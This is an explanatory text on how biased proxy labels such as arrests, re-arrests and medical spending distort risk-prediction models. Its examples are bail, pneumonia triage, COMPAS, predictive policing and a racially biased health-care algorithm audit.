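An invented example of 1,000 defendants with identical files shows when that goes wrong. Half have family in court, and 10% of these would miss their court date if released. The other half have nobody there, and 40% would miss it. The judge notices who has family there, and releases 450 of the first half but only 150 of the second.

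| | Released | Missed court | Jailed | Would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family in court | 450 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| No family in court | 150 | 60 | 350 | 140 |
| Total | 600 | 105 | 400 | 145 |

Among those released, 17.5% missed court. If the court relied on that figure and released all 1,000, 25% would miss court. Nobody could detect the difference from the file, because it doesn't mention the family.

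Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they knew, and ask which of them a stricter policy should have jailed. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter ones jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the model's predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an extra 6.3 points. *The Selective Labels Problem* develops a comparison of this type, called "contraction", and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses the fact that a defendant whom one judge jails might have gone free under another.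 The approach needs several decision-makers who differ in leniency. It can show what would happen if lenient judges jailed more people, but it reveals much less about defendants whom every judge would jail.

Even a good estimate can go out of date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* repeats a warning from Koepke and Robinson about "zombie predictions", which come from data that predate a reform. If a court introduces services that help released defendants stay out of trouble, a model trained on earlier cases will overestimate the defendants' risk.

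### When private knowledge helps

The judge's observation of the family spoils the training data in the bail example, but similar knowledge does not in an umbrella task. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house. The researchers hid from the model the three that individually best predicted the price: the quality of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. These hidden facts gave participants a chance to improve on the model, and they could not confound the training data because nobody's past decision had determined which houses had a price or what it was.

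Guerdan and colleagues accordingly treat Z as a threat in tasks of the drug type and as a possible advantage in tasks of the umbrella type, but a single task can involve both. The hotline worker who heard fear in a caller's voice has made the old records harder to learn from, but the same skill may help the worker notice on the next call that a score is too low. Z threatens the training and testing of the model, but it can help the person using the model.

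Private knowledge can do either only if it is relevant. If judges react to something that has no bearing on what a defendant will do, there is no arrow from Z to the outcome and so no confounding. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs of this in New York. They trained a second model to imitate the judges using only the file, and ranked defendants by how likely the model was to release them. Releasing people in that order gave much better results than the judges had achieved. Whatever moved the judges away from their usual pattern (perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance) seems on the whole to have made their decisions worse. The invented example, in which the judge reads the courtroom well, may therefore exaggerate the confounding in real bail data. Kleinberg and colleagues also report similar overall results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see.

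### What the diagram leaves open

A causal diagram shows which errors are possible but not how large they are. In the table of 1,000 defendants, the court would know only that 600 went free and 105 of them missed court. If none of the 400 in jail would have missed court, the true rate is 10.5%. If all of them would have, it is 50.5%. Any rate in between fits the records equally well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows more generally that the data give only partial answers when a judge may have seen more than the file contains. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that labels are missing at random among people with the same file, and that everyone had some chance of receiving a label.

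Measurement error poses a similar difficulty. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) presents a method for estimating how far a biased record departs from the truth, but the method relies on a restrictive model of the error and needs additional measurements that depend on the true outcome and not on whatever distorts the record. New data don't automatically help, because the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve, as D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

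The conclusions also depend on drawing the right arrows. A bank that believes its loan officers go strictly by the file will leave out the arrow from Z to D and conclude that it has no confounding. The bank can't check this from its records, because they don't contain Z. The diagram also leaves out any effect that treating one person has on another. If tutored pupils help their friends with homework, untutored pupils' results no longer show what would happen without the programme.

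These diagrams also leave out time, and they can't contain the loops that real decisions create. An arrest this year goes into the file that a judge reads next year, and someone who is jailed can lose their job, which may affect how they behave later. Guerdan and colleagues restrict their framework to single decisions and acknowledge that feedback matters when decisions come in sequence. A court could redraw the diagram for each year, with this year's proxy among next year's covariates, but it would then need assumptions about how one year affects the next.

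The diagram also has room for only one target outcome, but decision-makers often have other goals. Green and Chen, whose work Guerdan and colleagues discuss, draw a separate diagram in which judges weigh risk against a defendant's culpability and the value of their freedom. Even with a perfect forecast of who would miss court, a judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who is legally innocent. People disagree about which of these goals belong in the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges in New York were supposed to consider only the risk of flight, while most other states also asked judges to consider public safety.

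### An accurate label for the wrong question

In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with a team on models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. The label was whether the patient died, which is about as reliable as medical records get. Caruana's model predicted it well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But a second model, which produced readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often in those hospitals, because physicians knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated them aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have given these patients low priority for admission.

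The philosopher Eran Tal builds a general account on this case in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023). Physicians wanted to know how patients would fare if they all received the same care, but the records showed how they had fared under different care. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias* and distinguishes it from more familiar faults in data, such as a clerk entering a positive test as negative, a test missing a disease, or developers using costs in place of illness. None of those faults occurred here, since the hospitals counted the deaths correctly and death was the outcome the physicians cared about.

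Better labels don't remove this bias. More data from the same hospitals would show the same pattern, because physicians would still give asthmatic patients extra care. Tal adds that the bias tends to grow as the data improve. The extra care did help these patients, so cleaner records show its benefit more clearly.

In Guerdan and colleagues' terms, the pneumonia model had no outcome measurement error. Alpha and beta were practically zero, and the fault was an intervention effect. Tal's category, target specification bias, covers more than intervention effects. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed with skin cancer at a later stage, so early cases among them may be scarce in the data even if every biopsy is accurate. Tal counts this as target specification bias too, because physicians want to know what diagnosis a patient would have received if the health system had served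 everyone equally well. In Guerdan and colleagues' diagram, it would count as selective labels or, if undiagnosed patients are recorded as healthy, as measurement error.

Their notation is more precise about which care "the same care for everyone" refers to. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients and 10% of the others would die as outpatients, but only 5% of either group would die in intensive care. Everyone gets the same care if all are outpatients or if all are in intensive care, but asthma doubles the risk of death in the first case and appears to make no difference in the second. A physician deciding whether to send someone home needs the outpatient figures, and selective intervention specifies that case. Tal recognises that physicians may want to compare several scenarios, and leaves the choice to clinical judgement.

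Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore vary the conditions inside an atomic clock, such as the density of the atoms, work out how it would run at zero density, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way, against the hypothetical outcome that physicians care about and with a margin of error. This method is hard to apply in medicine because a hospital would have to send asthmatic patients home and count the deaths to get the equivalent measurements.

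## Kinds of measurement error, and arrests as a stand-in for crime

The hospitals in the pneumonia case could count every death, but courts can't count every crime. Risk tools for bail, sentencing and parole therefore usually predict a new arrest in place of a new offence. The error equation from the clinic takes this form:

chance of arrest = (1 − β) × chance of offending + α × (1 − chance of offending)

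Here β is the chance that someone who offends escapes arrest, and α is the chance that police arrest someone who hasn't offended.

### Three kinds of error

The table gives the score that a perfect predictor of arrest would assign to people at three levels of true risk.

| Kind of error | α | β | True risk 30% | True risk 50% | True risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.2 | 0.2 | 38% | 50% | 74% |
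| One-sided | 0 | 0.4 | 18% | 30% | 54% |
| Group-specific, first group | 0.05 | 0.4 | 21.5% | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| Group-specific, second group | 0.05 | 0.1 | 30.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% |

Symmetric error pulls every score towards 50%. The ranking stays correct, as it does whenever everyone has the same error rates, and a court that uses a 50% cut-off selects the same people as it would with the true risks. Other cut-offs no longer match the true risks. If the court uses a 30% cut-off, it selects everyone whose true risk is above about 17%.

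With one-sided error, each score is 60% of the true risk, so a person scores above 50% only if their true risk is above 83%. A court that knew β could correct for this by lowering its cut-off.

A single cut-off cannot correct for error that differs between groups. Two people from different groups who both have a true risk of 30% receive scores of 21.5% and 30.5%, and someone in the first group would need a true risk of about 46% to score 30.5%.

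### Fair on arrests, unfair on offences

Researchers often test a risk tool for fairness by comparing its error rates across groups. The tool's false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags as high risk, and its false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag. These rates describe errors in the tool's predictions, unlike alpha and beta, which describe errors in the label. A tool satisfies *equalised odds* if both rates are the same in every group. Courts have no record of offences, so researchers calculate the rates from arrests.

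Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit an offence. Police arrest all 400 in one district but only 200 in the other, and they never arrest anyone innocent.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people with an arrest | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Flagged, among people without an arrest | 120 of 600 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
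| Flagged, among people who offended | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Flagged, among people who did not offend | 120 of 600 (20%) | 40 of 600 (7%) |

The tool satisfies equalised odds when judged by arrests, but when judged by offences it flags innocent people three times as often in the heavily policed district as in the other. In the other district, 160 of the people it flags look like mistakes because they were not arrested, but 120 of them did offend. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that a tool that satisfies equalised odds on a faulty label also satisfies it on the true outcome if the label's error rates are the same in each group. This is not guaranteed if the error rates differ.

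Enforcing the test can even create unfairness. Suppose the tool was fair at first, flagging 60% of offenders and 20% of innocent people in both districts. Measured by arrests, its false positive rate would be 20% in the heavily policed district and 30% in the other. A developer who closed that gap by flagging fewer people in the lightly policed district could end up with the tool in the table. Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* that equalised-odds constraints may also increase discrimination in health care when the outcome is mismeasured.

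The table also assumes that the tool flags offenders who were never arrested as often as it flags those who were. It might instead flag them as rarely as it flags other people without an arrest, and the arrest records would look the same. In that case, the tool would flag 20% of innocent people in both districts, but 60% of offenders in one and 40% in the other.

### How much error would overturn a fairness finding?

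Nobody knows how many offenders are hidden or what scores they have. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, therefore ask how many there would have to be to change a conclusion. For any given number, they calculate the results in two extreme cases, where the hidden offenders are either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring people without an arrest. With 200 hidden offenders in the lightly policed district, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 27%, and the tool could miss 30% to 70% of offenders.

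They applied this *sensitivity analysis* to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. The false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were *calibrated*, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were re-arrested at similar rates. Several researchers then proved that when re-arrest rates differ between groups, a tool generally can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates. Many people concluded that the gaps ProPublica found were a side effect of black defendants' higher re-arrest rate.

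Fogliato and his co-authors tested that reading by supposing that white and black defendants reoffend equally often but that white defendants escape arrest more often. That would require 12% of the white defendants to be hidden reoffenders, people who reoffended without being arrested. Under most assumptions about the hidden reoffenders' scores, the gaps in error rates would be even larger than ProPublica reported. The gap in false negative rates would shrink only if COMPAS detected hidden reoffenders better than it detected those who were arrested, which seems unlikely.

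The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is more fragile. It could be overturned if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and 7% might be enough whatever their scores. In a second test, twenty hidden reoffenders were enough if all of them scored 8 out of 10. The tool's AUROC for white defendants is about 0.69 when measured against arrests. If 12% of them were hidden reoffenders, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

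Reoffending that goes undetected can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to correct the tool would be a mistake.

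The main analysis assumes that police make no false arrests and that the records capture every reoffence by a black defendant. The second assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because the hidden share can represent how much more offending goes unrecorded among white defendants than among black defendants. But the method can't establish whether 4% is realistic. Researchers need evidence on who gets arrested for which offences to determine that.

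### Arrests for violent crime

Researchers who distrust arrest data often make an exception for violent crime. Police have less freedom to overlook a robbery than marijuana possession, and the racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violent crime. Earlier researchers concluded from such evidence that arrests for violent crime measure offending with almost no racial bias.

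*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this claim using incident reports that police in sixteen US states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The reports describe the offenders in crimes that police knew about, whether or not anyone was arrested. The analysis includes about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each black or white.

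| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, white offenders were more likely than black offenders to be arrested, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Police in each area arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for about half of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so Tennessee's overall gap was 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. Averaged over the sixteen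 states, the gap within a state was 6 points for simple assault and 2 points each for rape and murder.

The researchers also tried to isolate the role of race by adjusting for weapons, injuries, location and other circumstances. The estimate changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they looked at, so they draw no causal conclusion. They suggest that police may put less effort into solving assaults on black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. The FBI data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record whether witnesses cooperated.

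If these rates are right, a model that predicts violent arrests could understate the risk of black defendants relative to white ones, at least for assault and robbery. But the data omit crimes the police never learned of, and some police departments may not have submitted cases that ended without an arrest.

Arrest rates differ more between offences than they do in most comparisons between races. Even among rapes known to police, only about a quarter led to an arrest, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that a risk tool could severely underestimate the danger from sex offenders. An arrest rate isn't the same as 1 − β, though, because the rate applies to a single crime, while β applies to a person over a follow-up period. If each robbery independently carries a 25% chance of arrest, someone who commits one has a 75% chance of escaping arrest, and someone who commits five has a 24% chance. So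 β can differ between occasional and persistent offenders of the same race in the same city.

### Drug arrests and what police can see

The evidence of racial bias is much stronger for drugs. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, combined FBI incident data for 2017 to 2019 with a national survey on drug use. They calculated separate enforcement rates for black and white residents of each county by dividing recorded incidents of marijuana use, possession or buying by the group's estimated days of marijuana use. In 1,494 of 2,083 counties (72%), the black rate was more than twice the white rate.

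Differences in how people buy marijuana explain some of this. Among male users aged 18 to 25 who lived above the poverty line, 35% of black users and 20% of white users reported buying in public. Black users in this group also bought more often, and more of them bought from strangers. When the researchers counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell to 574 (28%).

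The target outcome determines whether that adjustment makes arrests a better label. If a court wants to know who will break the drug laws again, a drug purchase in a park counts the same as one in a living room. The person in the park is more likely to be arrested, so a model trained on arrests will give that person a higher score, even if police never treat anyone differently because of race.

A change in the law can reduce arrests and still make them a more uneven label. Recorded marijuana incidents fell in all six states that legalised the drug during the 2010s and had suitable data, but the racial ratio rose in four. Butcher and colleagues suggest that activities that stayed illegal, such as public use, may be more common among black users.

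The estimates rely on self-reported drug use. Black respondents may under-report their use more than white respondents do, which would inflate the ratio, although Butcher and colleagues don't think the effect is large enough to explain it. The FBI data don't record what led police to search someone, so it is unclear how many of these cases began with a traffic stop. Enforcement also differed by race for driving under the influence, where the black rate was more than twice the white rate in 73% of counties with data.

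### Crimes that nobody reports

Software for "hot-spot" policing predicts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Critics have warned of a feedback loop in which patrols lead to arrests, which then attract more patrols. Some developers reply that they train their models on victims' reports and leave out arrests and drug offences.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether that solves the problem. The researchers used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, which asked whether they had been victims of a crime that year and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these figures, deleted the unreported crimes,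 and trained a model on the rest. The model was similar to that of PredPol, a large US vendor, and each day it picked the 50 square kilometres with the most predicted crime.

The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the survey and the lowest reporting rate, and the model assigned it only 20% as many hot spots as it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, got 126% of the number it should have had. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. The simulation did not include police decisions about whom to stop or arrest, so the whole bias comes from differences in how often victims report crimes.

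Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong places within a district. The correction multiplies every prediction in a district by the same amount, so it can't show which streets the missing reports came from. To fix that, a city would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately. The artificial crimes followed the same kind of pattern that the model assumes, which favours the software. The simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

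Reporting is not always lowest in poor or minority areas. In one US study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. A report also has to be entered in the database. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes research in Kensington that found police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents.

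Recent simulations differ in how they model crime reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) applies a single reporting rate to all neighbourhoods of Baltimore, which rules out the effect found in Bogotá, and acknowledges this as a limitation. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of Bolivia, counts victims and police reports separately. There, a reform that increases trust in the police can raise the number of recorded crimes without changing the number of victims. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people are more willing to report crimes when they see the police as legitimate. Hot-spot software trained on such records could therefore predict more crime in places where only trust in the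 police has increased.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to find places where reporting looks unusual. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many crimes are missing from the records.

Developers can also choose offences whose records depend less on the police. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh that used murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault for this reason. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, and 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. Using these offences avoids much of the feedback loop, but many of them still go unreported. In a 2018 US survey, victims had reported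 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. If police make an arrest in about a quarter of the rapes they know of, roughly one rape in sixteen leads to an arrest. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources with different definitions.

### Errors in the COMPAS data

ProPublica's data on COMPAS have problems beyond the gap between arrest and offence. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that US courts may detain people before trial mainly to prevent flight or violent crime. The data follow defendants for two years, so they count arrests made long after a case closed. Other pretrial tools predict missed court dates and call this "flight risk", although many people miss court because they can't leave work or have no transport.

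*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a processing mistake that further distorts the data. ProPublica meant to keep only people it could follow for two years, but it applied that rule only to people who were not re-arrested. It therefore kept too many people who were re-arrested, which made the re-arrest rate in the data artificially high.

The covariates have errors too, because a defendant's earlier arrests depend on the same police practices as later ones. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that three past arrests suggested only that a black man had been living in the city, whereas a white man with three arrests was probably dangerous. A model that treats the two records as equal will misestimate the risk of one of the men, even if the label is accurate.

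Bao and colleagues advise against using the data as a general benchmark for fairness methods, but researchers still do. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism and reports COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses COMPAS as its real-world case study. The data can show whether two algorithms behave differently, but any fairness result they produce is about re-arrest as recorded in this dataset. The same limit applies to the sensitivity analysis described above, whose percentages illustrate the method better than they describe Broward County.

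### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers usually give a model all the information they have, assuming it will ignore whatever doesn't help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can backfire when the label is biased.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, and in each the same 500 people commit an offence every year. Police arrest 80% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. A model has to predict next year's arrests for people who had no arrest last year.

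| People with no arrest last year | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 600 | 900 |
| Will offend next year | 100 (17%) | 400 (44%) |
| Will be arrested next year | 80 (13%) | 80 (9%) |

Where police catch most offenders, a clean record is stronger evidence that a person hasn't offended, so the people in the first neighbourhood are much less likely to offend. They are still more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input predicts arrests more accurately but ranks the two groups in the wrong order by risk of offending. A model without that input gives everyone in the table a score of about 11%, which is too low for both groups but doesn't reverse their order.

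The general rule is that leaving out a feature tends to improve predictions of the target outcome if, among people who are alike on every other covariate, the feature goes with a higher chance of the proxy but a lower chance of the target outcome, or the other way round. The proof also requires the model's prediction to change linearly with the feature. Developers can check in their data how the feature relates to the proxy, but they have to rely on what they know about policing to judge how it relates to the target outcome.

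Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The data contained real re-arrests but no record of offending, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model was better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and the fuller model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Courts therefore can't determine from arrest data whether to leave out location.

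Their second test did not need simulated outcomes like these, because the data included later illness as well as spending. The researchers trained two models to predict patients' medical costs and used each to fill places in a programme of extra care. One model used 150 covariates, including past costs and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. With the second model, the programme enrolled more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the number of places, and also more black patients.

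## Medical spending and diagnosis records as stand-ins for illness

Programmes like the one in that test are common in the United States, where health systems call them "high-risk care management". They give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the country each year.

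Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest of these products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, but these researchers also had its inputs, its label and records of what later happened to the patients, so they could trace the cause of the bias as well as measure it.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

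The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. The health system treated the prediction as a measure of need and automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their physicians and asked whether the programme would help.

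The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the researchers compared the score with costs and illness in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured illness mainly by counting active chronic conditions. They tested calibration by comparing the average costs and illness of Black and white patients with the same score.

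| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score had roughly the same medical costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic referral, they had 26.3% more chronic conditions than the white patients.

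Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, and higher blood pressure and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers did not count deaths in their own sample, but they estimate from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

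The programme could have distorted these comparisons by making enrolled patients healthier. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect, and Guerdan and colleagues later re-analysed the audit data separately for enrolled and unenrolled patients.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what the share would be without the gap in health, Obermeyer and colleagues compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

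The audit's best-known number, 46.5%, comes from swaps that used the patients' recorded health, which a working model would have to predict in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly attributes the rise to changing the algorithm's label from cost to illness. When the researchers retrained a model on chronic conditions, the Black share of its highest-risk group was 26.7%, much higher than the 14.1% for an equivalent model trained on cost but well short of 46.5%.

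### From unequal care to a lower place in the queue

The bias is in the spending data before anyone trains a model. Black patients in the audit had medical costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Also holding the specific illnesses constant reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

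Average annual spending was higher for Black patients ($8,442) than for white patients ($7,540), because Black patients had more active conditions on average (1.90, against 1.20). Spending on Black patients was lower only when they were compared with equally ill white patients, so a comparison of averages would have hidden the gap.

Obermeyer and colleagues give two broad explanations from earlier research. Insured patients can still struggle to get care if they are poor, because they lack transport or can't leave work or children. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or distrust. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white provider. The audit doesn't measure how much each explanation contributes.

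Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions will cost $8,000, and a Black patient with the same four will cost $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,500, the white patient will qualify, but the Black patient would need a fifth condition.

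Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this. The inputs include last year's costs, which already reflect the difference in access and help predict the same difference next year. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus recommend that developers include access to care in the causal diagram even when they have no data on it.

In their 2021 essay on predicting A while hoping for B, Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe this mechanism as distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. The audit's figures suggest why. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a routine comparison of accuracy by race would probably have missed the bias. If the developers had instead trained the algorithm on too few Black patients, its predictions for them would probably have been worse, and the same comparison could have revealed the problem.

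### The same data with three labels

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

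| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained to predict, but none does badly on the others, so a developer who looked only at the first three columns could defend choosing any of the models. The models differ much more in the last column, where the Black share almost doubles from the first model to the third.

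Physicians made the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had picked the same numbers of patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that physicians made up for a small part of the bias, though by their own significance test a difference this small could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made the group 29.2% Black.

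The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the algorithm's label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

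This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because the researchers changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence about patients' care, because the result came from a test on past records. In 2019, the manufacturer and the researchers still only hoped to include the improvements in a later version.

### What if the programme exists to save money?

A health system could reply that its programme is meant to cut spending, so cost is the target outcome, not a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable, because saving money was at least part of the programme's purpose and the rest of the industry made the same choice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

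But a programme can't always save much on patients who cost a lot. Someone whose illness is stable on an expensive drug has a high predicted cost and may gain little from another nurse. According to evidence the researchers cite, care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home.

A programme that aims only to save money should focus more on avoidable cost than total cost. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of it, while the one trained on total cost captured 18.7%. The avoidable-cost model also selected a group with about one and a half times the share of Black patients found in the total-cost model's group. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model. The financial argument is therefore a reason to change the label,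 but it doesn't settle which label to use instead, because "avoidable" here describes where the spending occurred, and some hospital stays would happen whatever the programme did.

Total cost is the right target for some other jobs. A payer organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including frontline care, care management, actuarial work and marketing. A cost prediction has no outcome measurement error when an actuary uses it to estimate what members will cost next year. If a care manager uses the same prediction to decide who is sickest, cost becomes a proxy for illness.

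### Illnesses that nobody diagnosed

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for illness, because a condition enters the record only if a clinician finds it. The barriers that reduce a patient's spending can also prevent a diagnosis. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists substandard care and poor access among the reasons that medical data miss illness.

This objection weakens the case for the remedy more than it weakens the audit's finding. If missed diagnoses are more common among Black patients, the audit understates how much sicker they were than white patients. For example, if physicians had missed 10% of Black patients' conditions and 5% of white patients', the 4.8 and 3.8 conditions at the 97th percentile would really be about 5.3 and 4.0, and the gap would be 33% instead of 26%. But a model trained on the count would still rank some ill patients too low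 because nobody had diagnosed them.

Laboratory results can show illness that diagnosis records miss, since a high blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a physician enters a diagnosis of diabetes. But people who never see a physician have no readings. Other researchers have since estimated health as a hidden quantity from several records, which requires its own assumptions.

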